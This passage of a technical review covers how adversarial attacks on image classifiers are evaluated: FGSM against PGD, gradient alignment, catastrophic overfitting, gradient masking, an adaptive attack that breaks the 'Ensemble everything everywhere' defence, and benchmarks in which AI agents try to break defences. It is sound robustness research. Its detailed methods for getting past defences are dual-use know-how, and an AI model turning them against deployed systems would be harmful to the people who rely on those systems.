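Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, turned this into a number. They compute the gradient at the original image x and again at a random point x + η in the box, and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

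gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

The average runs over test images and over η, whose entries are uniform between −ε and ε. The result is 1 if the loss is linear in the box, and close to 0 if the gradients at different points are nearly at right angles. Computing it requires two gradients per sample and no iterative attack.

An untrained ResNet-18 with random weights has an alignment of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion plot how alignment changes during standard training but don't give figures. They do give figures for a network they trained on FGSM images. When its alignment was about 0.95, its accuracy was 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD, and its average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above its loss under FGSM. The network then underwent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during training on one-step attacks,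 and its alignment fell to 0.05. In all their experiments, alignment rose and fell with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations.

FGSM can do poorly even when the alignment is moderately high. The two-pixel loss has an alignment of 0.98 at a radius of 2.5, where FGSM is still optimal. At a radius of 8, the alignment is still 0.78, but FGSM achieves only 15% of the possible increase in loss. The alignment is an average that includes many points where the gradient has barely turned, while at the corner (8, 8), where FGSM ends up, the cosine is −0.40.

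The same thing can happen in 3,072 dimensions, because random points lie closer to the original than FGSM's corner does. At 8/255, the perturbation η has a typical l2 length of 1.00, compared with 1.74 for the FGSM perturbation. To measure the effect of length, Andriushchenko and Flammarion took perturbations with every value at ±8/255, set a growing share of the values to zero, and compared the true loss with its linear approximation on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The approximation error depended strongly on the l2 length, even though the l-infinity size never changed. It was also much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random signs. Both findings held for a standard ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one.

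So the linear approximation is least accurate in the direction where FGSM relies on it. Comparing the losses that FGSM and PGD reach is a more direct way to measure how well FGSM does on a particular model.

### How much of the loss one step reaches

Tramèr and colleagues made that comparison, but on ImageNet. For 1,000 test images, they divided the loss after a single step towards the least likely class by the loss after an iterative attack. The ratio averaged 19% for a standard Inception v3 network and 17% for a standard Inception ResNet v2. Their phrase "within 19%" of the optimum must mean that the step reached 19% of it, not that it fell 19% short, because they describe 7% on another model as a drop. The iterative attack may not have found the maximum loss, in which case the true shares are even lower.

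They also found that the cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 for the standard Inception v3. If both perturbations moved every pixel value by the full radius, they would agree on about 56.5% of the signs. Two random sign patterns of that size would have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero, so the gradient at the original image carries a little information about where the multi-step attack ends up.

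For the networks trained on one-step attacks, the shares were 7% and 8%, and the cosine for the Inception v3 version was 0.02. That network's average gradient was longer than the standard network's (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss doesn't explain these results. One step did worse on this network because the gradient pointed in the wrong direction.

These ImageNet networks take far larger inputs than CIFAR networks do, and Tramèr and colleagues ran their other tests at 16/256, twice the usual CIFAR radius. The share could well be much higher for a standard CIFAR network at 2/255.

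Jung and colleagues provide indirect evidence from CIFAR-10. For each of their 6,466 networks, they computed the size of the Jacobian (the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel value) and a measure of curvature based on second derivatives. Both measures ranked the networks much as the attacks did at small radii, but not at larger ones. This is expected if the loss is simple enough near an image for local derivatives to describe it and becomes more complicated further out. A simpler explanation for part of the mismatch is that PGD at larger radii leaves standard networks with so little accuracy that their ranking is mostly noise.

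### When both attacks have already won

The accuracy gap between two attacks can't be larger than the accuracy left by the weaker one. If FGSM cuts a model's accuracy to 5%, PGD can lower it by at most 5 more points, even if it raises the loss much further. For example, Mądry and colleagues measured 6.4% accuracy under FGSM at a radius of 0.3 on a standard MNIST network, so a stronger attack could lower accuracy only slightly more.

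The same effect makes the gap between FGSM and PGD look smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In the results from Devaguptapu and colleagues, PGD lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 28 points more than FGSM does on CIFAR-10, but by only 11 points more on CIFAR-100. However, the CIFAR-100 network started at 63.9% clean accuracy, and PGD leaves it with about a third of the accuracy that FGSM leaves, compared with nearly half on CIFAR-10. By that measure, the extra steps matter more on CIFAR-100.

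Saturation is common when comparing two many-step attacks at 8/255, since any competent one brings a standard CIFAR network's accuracy close to zero. It seldom explains a tie between FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, because FGSM leaves accuracy at 27% or more in all the CIFAR-10 results in the table above. Raising the radius is not a reliable fix, because the single step may overshoot, as the two-pixel example suggests. An evaluator who wants to compare the attacks should instead choose a smaller radius, at which the weaker attack leaves about half of the images correctly classified.

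### A weak iterative attack

PGD can also tie with FGSM because it is poorly tuned. In the two-pixel example with a radius of 8, PGD with two steps of one level from the original image stops at (2, 2), where the loss is 6.4. FGSM reaches the same loss at (8, 8). Both losses are far below the maximum of 41.6. The oversized step that makes PGD cycle in this example produces the same misleading tie.

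This may partly explain the results in *Explainability-Guided Defense*. Its CIFAR-100 baseline kept 23.1% accuracy under PGD at 0.01, or 2.6 levels, while Redgrave and Czajka's standard CIFAR-100 network kept 1.7% under AutoAttack at only 2 levels. The networks differ, and the two papers may not use the same pixel scale. But if the PGD attack was weak, the 7-point gap to FGSM understates how far additional steps could lower accuracy.

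Kurakin and colleagues give the best-documented case of one step nearly matching many, on ImageNet. At a radius of 8 levels, their standard Inception v3 network's accuracy was 27.2% under one step towards the least likely class and 26.4% under the basic iterative method. At 2 and 4 levels, the single-step attack was slightly stronger.

The two attacks maximise different things, however. The basic iterative method pushes the image away from its true class, and the single step pulls it towards a chosen wrong one. Kurakin and colleagues also ran the versions that make a fair comparison possible:

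| Attack | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, towards least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, towards least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| One step, away from true class (FGSM) | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Iterative, away from true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

With the same target, extra steps lower accuracy at 8 levels from 27.2% to 1.8% in one comparison and from 37.9% to 26.4% in another, so one step no longer does nearly as well as many in either. The second comparison is approximate because the FGSM row comes from a separately trained network with slightly lower clean accuracy.

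One attack in the table leaves 1.8% accuracy at 8 levels, so the network's true robust accuracy there is at most 1.8%, and the figure of about 27% from the two matching attacks is too high by at least about 25 points. The single step matched an iterative attack away from the true class that had stalled, hardly improving between 4 and 16 levels. One plausible reason is that the iterative attack's gradient almost vanishes on images the network classifies with great confidence, so that rounding wipes out the signs.

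With a limit of 2 levels, the one-step and many-step least-likely-class attacks are only 7.5 points apart, compared with 25 points at 8 levels. So even on ImageNet, one step does fairly well when the limit is small enough.

### Errors that hide the loss

Accuracy measures only whether the label changed. Suppose that in the two-pixel example the label changes once the loss has risen by 6. With a radius of 8, FGSM raises the loss by 6.4 and PGD by 41.6, so each counts as one success. If the class boundary were farther away, so that the label changed only after a rise of 7, the same attacks would give different results, with PGD succeeding and FGSM failing.

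A CIFAR-10 network always misclassifies an image when its loss is above 2.30, so an attack that raises the loss to 3 on every image leaves the same zero accuracy as one that raises it to 30. Standard networks can have very high losses within the l-infinity limit, so much of the increase in loss that PGD achieves on them does not reduce accuracy any further.

Tramèr and colleagues' results make the distortion visible. The single step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the standard Inception v3. Its error rate at 16/256 was nevertheless 69.6%, and taking two steps raised this only to 86.3%. By loss, one step looks feeble, and by errors it does about four-fifths as well as two. (Both error rates include the 22% of images that the network gets wrong without any attack.)

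A stricter measure of attack success can show a difference between one step and many even when top-1 accuracy is nearly equal. ImageNet papers often report top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. In Kurakin and colleagues' results at 8 levels, top-1 accuracy was 27.2% under the single step and 26.4% under the basic iterative method, but top-5 accuracy was 55.1% and 30.2%. The single step had often moved the true class out of first place but left it in the top five, whereas the iterative attack had usually pushed it out of the top five. Part of this gap again comes from the difference in targets, since the iterative attack was set to lower the true class's probability.

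Top-5 accuracy makes little sense with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, though it would work on CIFAR-100. Reporting the average loss next to the accuracy works on both and requires no extra computation, because the attack already calculates the loss.

### What the theory of random networks adds

Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed in 2014 that networks are close enough to linear for one gradient to be sufficient. Theorists have since proved versions of this for networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

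f(x) = (1/√k)·[ a_1·ψ(w_1·x) + … + a_k·ψ(w_k·x) ]

Here x has d entries and an l2 length of √d, k is the number of hidden units, and ψ is the activation function. The weights in each w are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and each a is +1 or −1 at random. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. There is no correct answer in this setting, so an adversarial example means a small change to x that flips the sign of f(x).

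The argument for smooth activation functions needs three estimates, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output f(x) is of size about 1.
2. The gradient of f has a length of about 1, whatever the dimension.
3. The second derivatives are so small that the gradient changes by only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, when x moves by a distance of 1.

The first two estimates imply that a gradient step of some constant length against the sign of f is long enough to flip that sign, if the gradient barely changes along the step. The third implies that the gradient does barely change when d is large. The step is tiny compared with the input, which has length √d.

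The proof holds when the number of hidden units, k, grows more slowly than exponentially in d. The slope of the rectified linear unit jumps at zero, so Bubeck and colleagues need a different argument for it, which requires k to be between roughly d·log²(d) and exp(d^0.24). In their experiments with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the output for all 10,000 samples once d and k were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

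Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers. They also showed that it must fail for very deep random networks, which compute an almost constant function that no small step can flip. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much wider range of activation functions. Their proof needs to show only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient direction, not throughout a neighbourhood of x.

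All three papers measure the perturbation by its l2 length and step along the gradient itself, while FGSM uses the l-infinity norm and the gradient's sign. This difference should matter little for Bubeck and colleagues' result, because they show that the gradient is almost constant in a whole l2 ball, and a small enough l-infinity box fits inside that ball. Montanari and Wu's result doesn't transfer so easily, because their proof covers only the gradient direction, which the sign step doesn't follow.

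A rough calculation gives the radius that such a network would need at CIFAR's size. If the gradient has length 1 and its 3,072 entries look like Gaussian noise, a sign step changes the output by about 0.8·ε·√3072, or 44ε. Shifting the output by 1 then takes ε = 0.023 for inputs whose entries have a typical size of 1. CIFAR pixel values have a typical size of about 0.53, so the radius falls to 0.012, or 3 levels. Real standard networks have a similar radius, if anything a smaller one. Redgrave and Czajka's network lost most of its accuracy at 1 or 2 levels.

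This agreement isn't a proof, because the theorems describe networks before training, and training changes the weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 before training, which fits the theorems. They also prove that alignment in an l-infinity box is at least 0.5 for a random network with one convolutional layer, in the limit of many filters and image patches. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite one result on trained two-layer networks, but it applies only when there are at most about √d training examples. For CIFAR, that limit is about 55 images, and the training set has 50,000.

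The measurements settle part of the open question. At a radius of 8/255, FGSM leaves 32.7% accuracy and PGD leaves 3.5%, so trained CIFAR-10 networks are not nearly linear across a box of that size. The theory makes it unsurprising that one step causes many errors. It is a reasonable guide to the first few levels, but it does not justify skipping PGD at 8/255.

### Robust models need their own comparison

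Whether one step is enough depends on the shape of the loss around the images, which depends on the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways, and the gap between its accuracy under FGSM and under PGD after standard training did not predict the gap after either kind of adversarial training. After standard training, accuracy was 29 points higher under FGSM than under PGD. After adversarial training with PGD, the gap was 10 points, using the 20-step attack. After training on FGSM images, it was 95 points, with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

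If two attacks both drive a standard model's accuracy almost to zero, their tie is even weaker evidence that they are equally strong, because it may only show that the model is easy to fool. The quality of the attack matters most on a robust model, which keeps perhaps half of its accuracy under attack. Many of its images are close to a class boundary, so a slightly higher loss can decide whether the label changes.

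In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, a second gradient step added about 17 points to the standard network's error rate. On the version trained with one-step attacks, it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 58.3%. Someone who had checked only the standard network might have expected a modest increase there too, but the one-step attack missed more than half of the errors that the two-step attack produced.

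Results on standard models can also lead readers to underestimate FGSM against robust ones. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) searched for good designs among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Over 100 runs of one search method, the chosen networks averaged 69.3% accuracy under FGSM and 68.8% under PGD at 3/255. That half-point gap is smaller than the gap for any of the standard models above. At 8/255 the same networks averaged 53.2% under FGSM and 47.8% under PGD, so FGSM again overstated their robustness.

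## When gradient attacks make a model look safer than it is

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images looked robust under FGSM but had no accuracy under PGD. An attacker could still compute its gradients, but a single step along them no longer produced images that the network misclassified. Researchers call this gradient masking, one of the most common reasons a defence that did well in its own evaluation later turns out to be weak.

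### Training on FGSM images

Mądry and colleagues trained a simple ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table compares training on FGSM images with training on PGD images, all at 8/255.

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
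| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks classify FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, so FGSM no longer works as an attack on these networks. PGD at the same radius still makes them misclassify nearly every test image.

This was not visible in the training loss. The loss on FGSM images ended at 0.0115 for the simple network and 0.0056 for the wide one, which looks almost perfect. PGD training left the simple network with a loss of 1.11, about a hundred times higher, but made it far more robust.

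### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet. Their FGSM-trained network had 76.6% accuracy on clean images, 86.2% on FGSM images at a radius of 2 levels and 88.7% at 8 levels. They called this label leaking, and defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without using it.

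FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. If FGSM pushes most cat pictures towards "dog" by adding a faint, characteristic texture, a network trained on thousands of these pictures can learn to associate that texture with the label "cat". Kurakin and colleagues thought this was possible because a single step is a simple, predictable transformation. The effect disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations vary more.

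The effect also disappeared when they trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the true label. Accuracy was then higher on clean images (77.3%) than on images attacked at 8 levels (73.4%), as one would expect. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM computed from the true label, and suggested using the network's own prediction instead.

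Following that advice stops the leak, but the measurement can still make a network look much safer than it is. A network they trained on least-likely-class steps had 74.5% accuracy under the same one-step attack at 8 levels. Under the iterative attack towards the least likely class, a network trained in the same way had 3.0% accuracy, barely more than the 1.8% of a standard network.

### A second solution to the training problem

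Tramèr and colleagues explained why this happens even without leaked labels. Training on FGSM images means choosing weights that make L(x_FGSM) small, where x_FGSM is the image that FGSM produces against those same weights. A sufficiently flexible network can do this in two very different ways:

- The loss is low everywhere in the box, so L(x_FGSM) ≈ max L ≈ 0. This network is robust.
- The loss is low at the FGSM image but high elsewhere in the box, so L(x_FGSM) is far below max L. This network is not robust, and FGSM just misses the bad images.

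The training program computes only L(x_FGSM), which can be low either because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. In ordinary training the images stay fixed, but here they depend on the weights, and sharp curvature close to each training image is enough to send the single step in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer didn't intend.

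One of their tests separates this explanation from ordinary overfitting. Even undefended networks easily classified one-step images made against the adversarially trained networks, which suggests that training had weakened the attack. If the trained networks had merely memorised what FGSM images look like, those images should still have fooled other networks.

To remedy this, they added training images attacked using other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not influence. In a note added in 2020, they say that training on multi-step attacks has since overtaken this method. They also mention a surprising result by Eric Wong and colleagues (2020), who made one-step training nearly as good as PGD training by adding a random start, tuning the step size and stopping early.

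### Catastrophic overfitting

Stopping early matters because the failure can be very sudden. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and tracked it on the test set. For about 22 epochs (passes through the training data) it behaved like a moderately robust model. Then, within roughly one epoch, it changed completely:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
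| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradients at random points in its box. After the collapse, the gradient at the original image was therefore almost unrelated to the gradient a few levels away. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have seen it double and might have thought the model had become more robust. A quick PGD test after each epoch would have exposed the collapse.

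Alignment averages over random points, so it can miss a sharp bend in one direction. Chongli Qin and colleagues (2019) used a stricter measure of local linearity. They searched iteratively for the point in the box where the loss differs most from its linear approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion preferred alignment for training because this search makes training take about as much computation as training with PGD.

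Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the box, took a step of 1.25ε, and clipped the result. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, this only raised the radius at which training collapsed. Plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255 and the random-start version up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start version also ended with 0% accuracy under PGD.

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because it produces varied perturbations, including some inside the l-infinity box instead of only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with 10-step PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner. The resulting network had 50.6% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations inside the box aren't necessary.

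Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. Clipping cuts off part of many steps, and other steps partly undo the random move. For a step of α, the typical l2 length of the result is

√3072 · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With α = 1.25ε, the perturbation from a random start is 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM step, equivalent to moving every value by about 7 levels instead of 8. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work equally well. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was nearly the same for the shorter step (45.4%) and the random start (45.6%), but lower for the full 8/255 step (36.4%).

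They also reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. On a clean image, most of its outputs were negative, and the rectified linear units set these to zero. Adding a little noise made nearly half of the outputs positive. The gradient passes only through positive outputs, so the noise changed its path through the network.

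A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If 2% of the filter's outputs are positive on the clean image, 50% are positive on the noisy one, 1% are positive on both, and all outputs count equally, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.01/√(0.02 × 0.50), or 0.10. The real network's alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71 when Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter's weights to zero. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for low alignment in the deep network.

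Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255 but made FGSM training about three times slower. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training was already stable at the usual small radii of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. They didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal could be due to chance. Either way, stable training on one dataset is weak evidence that training will be stable on another.

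### Other ways to lose the gradient

FGSM training masks a model's gradients by accident, but many published defences do so deliberately or through a design choice whose effect nobody checked. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) says a defence masks its gradients if they don't usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the common causes in 2018, and papers such as *REGroup* (2020) still sort them into shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients.

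Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some part of the defence has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 levels before classifying the image. Tiny changes to a pixel don't change its rounded value, so every derivative is zero, FGSM returns the original picture and measured robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. But if the pixel values are spread evenly, about half of them lie within 8 levels of a rounding threshold, and an attacker can push each of those across the threshold, which changes its rounded value by 32 levels. Attackers usually find such changes by rounding in the forward pass and treating rounding as the identity function in the backward pass.

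Defences that add noise or random transformations produce stochastic gradients, which differ from run to run. If the noise in one derivative is ten times as large as the derivative itself, a single run gets the sign right about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs cuts the noise to a tenth and raises this to about 84%. This averaging is called expectation over transformation, and it takes 100 times as much computation as a single run.

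Vanishing gradients are so small that rounding errors swamp them, for instance when one class score is far above the rest.

Adversarial training doesn't rule out masking either. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network learned filters that threshold pixel values. When they attacked it under an l2 limit, PGD failed even at a radius of 4.5, where the changes were big enough to alter what the digit looked like to a person. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, showed that the network was much weaker. Talluri's review of evaluation methods in *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, also masks gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

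### One defence, before and after

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published "Ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024. It classifies several copies of an image, each at a different resolution and with random noise. It also takes class scores from several layers of the network, not just the last, and combines them with an operation called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
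2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, return the third-highest of the remaining scores across the layers.

The defence looked promising because it had high clean accuracy, needed no adversarial training and held up well under AutoAttack. When an attack with no size limit started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat", the result also had cat-like features. Robust networks tend to behave this way, which suggested that the defence's gradients were informative.

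Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and, before attacking it, plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the space of images. The surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, though a local minimum remained, and averaging over many random choices removed the worst spikes. This suggested that randomness was a large part of the problem.

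They also ran a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that checks the attack instead of the defence. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should find all of these examples. The original attack found them in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support any claim about robustness.

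Their own attack used only existing ideas. The table shows its stages at 8/255, starting from plain PGD. Each row keeps the changes from the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
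| More averaging, tuned steps, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on both datasets came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that simpler model and tested the resulting images on the real defence. This probably works because CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, so a small change to the image can switch which layer counts and make the gradient jump, whereas a plain average always uses every layer.

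A separate adaptive attack, built on a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. It computed 100 gradients for every step and started with a radius three times the permitted 8/255, then shrank it to that limit. When an image counted as robust only if both attacks failed, accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6%, respectively.

These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so a result of 11% has a sampling error of about 3 points, far less than the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and more with it. The models behind their higher figures were larger or had trained for longer. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack those models because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released them.

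The attackers' first report also had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the attacked images, and a separate one checks the size of the perturbations and runs the original defence on the images. This precaution would be useful in any attack paper.

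### Why fixed attacks are not enough

AutoAttack runs the same way against every model. It could not detect that CrossMax was the obstacle, so it differentiated through CrossMax and got poor gradients. An adaptive attack begins with a person reading the defence, working out which part spoils the gradient, and removing or replacing that part for the attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already shown in 2020, by re-examining thirteen defences, that this takes care more than invention. Zhang and colleagues agree, and describe breaking a defence as mostly applying known techniques rigorously until the defence breaks or the techniques run out.

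Saying that an adaptive attack was tried is therefore a vague assurance, since nearly all thirteen of those defences had come with one. An evaluation is more convincing if the evaluators name the components that could block gradients and report what happened when they removed each one.

### Warning signs

Several quick checks can reveal a failing attack before anyone designs a better one. Each tests a property that a perfect attack must have, so failing one proves that the attack is imperfect. An attack can still pass every check and be weak.

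FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image, so a well-tuned PGD attack should never do worse than FGSM. If it does, the gradients away from the original image are unhelpful or the step size is wrong. Comparing the two attacks doesn't expose the problem in the FGSM-trained networks, whose FGSM results are worthless, because PGD beats FGSM on them by more than 90 points. It also can't expose the rounding defence, where the gradients are zero and both attacks leave every image unchanged.

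**Success stalls as the radius grows.** At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally sized classes can't exceed 10%. At a radius of 1, the attacker can swap in any picture, so accuracy must reach zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. An attack is failing if it leaves accuracy above these limits, or if it lowers accuracy less as the radius grows, as FGSM does on Kurakin and colleagues' label-leaking network.

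Addepalli and colleagues tested their defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 7-step PGD. Accuracy fell steadily to zero as the radius grew, which they took as a sign that gradients were not masked. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) makes the same argument, and adds that the loss on FGSM images rises steadily at small radii. Both results are reassuring, but an attack that succeeds at a huge radius may still miss adversarial examples at 8/255. Against "Ensemble everything everywhere", attacks with no perturbation limit produced a recognisable cat, yet AutoAttack at 8/255 missed most of the adversarial examples.

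A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and use a black-box method, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If images made against another network do more damage than an attack using the model's own gradients, those gradients are bad. Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations computed on undefended ImageNet networks often fooled networks they had trained on one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network passes this check, because 7-step PGD cut its accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself and to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy.

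Withstanding an attack that doesn't use the model's own gradients is better evidence of robustness when the attack is strong. When Mądry and colleagues computed the attack on a standard network instead of a copy of the defended model, accuracy was 86.0%, so that attack would have revealed little. *REGroup* reports that its defence withstood three attacks that use no gradients, and concludes that the defence does not mask gradients. A search without gradients can also fail because it has too many pixel values to explore in too few tries.

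If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the reported figure is too high, and the evaluator should run more steps until accuracy levels off. The continued fall suggests an unfinished attack more than gradient masking, since extra steps also lower accuracy a little on networks without masking. If accuracy has levelled off, PGD may have reached a peak of the loss, or it may be jumping back and forth between two images, as it did in the two-pixel example with a step of 8 levels.

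### Automating the evaluation

Adaptive attacks take skilled people a lot of time, and later work has shown that more than thirty published defences are ineffective. Several groups have therefore tried to automate these attacks, or at least to decide automatically where people should look.

Talluri's Auto-ART, an open-source toolkit, screens a model before any expensive attack. One of its checks, the first-order stationarity condition, looks at the last image of an attack. If g is the gradient there and δ the total change so far, the quantity is

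ε·(|g_1| + … + |g_3072|) − (g_1·δ_1 + … + g_3072·δ_3072)

A linear approximation of the loss at the attack's final point can be used to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the l-infinity box. A large estimate means the attack stopped before it reached a peak. An estimate near zero usually means the attack reached one, but vanished gradients also give zero.

On CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the toolkit flagged did mask their gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many masked models the toolkit missed. The toolkit also ranks models without attacking them, by how well their internal features separate the classes. This ranking puts about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack, so it could save a lot of computing time on ordinary models. But for a defence like Fort and Lakshminarayanan's,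 which AutoAttack misjudges, a ranking that agreed with AutoAttack would be wrong too.

AI agents can attempt adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 75 defence implementations. 51 come from the code of published research, and 24 are versions of known defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

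The agent works in four stages that copy what a human attacker would do: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, then extend FGSM to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code in the preprint, the agent completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. It usually failed at the second stage because the defence contained an operation with no obvious derivative. In one case it got around this by writing a fake gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which was nonzero but useless. When gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the correct fix.

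Some failures had nothing to do with gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old software library, because the models kept calling functions it doesn't have.

The version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML has stronger results. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course exercises and 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 87% and 37%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Newer models are much better at programming, so agents can probably do better than this now.

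The rates also can't reach 100%, because a robust defence counts as a failure for the agent. Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network, for example, keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under 20-step PGD. An agent may fail because the network is robust, because its gradients are masked, or because the code uses an old version of TensorFlow, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

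## The loss being maximised and automatic step sizes

An attack can lose its gradient because the loss is flat, even if nothing in the network blocks the gradient. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, and most of the measured robustness of a few published CIFAR-10 networks came from that choice. Evaluators also often choose the wrong step size. In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed replacing cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. They also proposed Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically.

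### When cross-entropy goes flat

Grouped by class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + sum over all i ≠ y of p_i·∇z_i

If the network is nearly certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every coefficient in the formula is close to 0. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the signs of the derivatives, but networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits and has no positive number below about 10^−45. Once the true class's logit exceeds the next largest by more than about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the first term disappears. Once the gap exceeds about 100, the other terms also round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not change the image.

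Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes no label, so the rescaled network has the same adversarial examples as the original. PGD on cross-entropy can still give the two networks very different scores. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* contrasts this with its own attack, which follows differences between logits and returns the same image whatever the scale of the logits.

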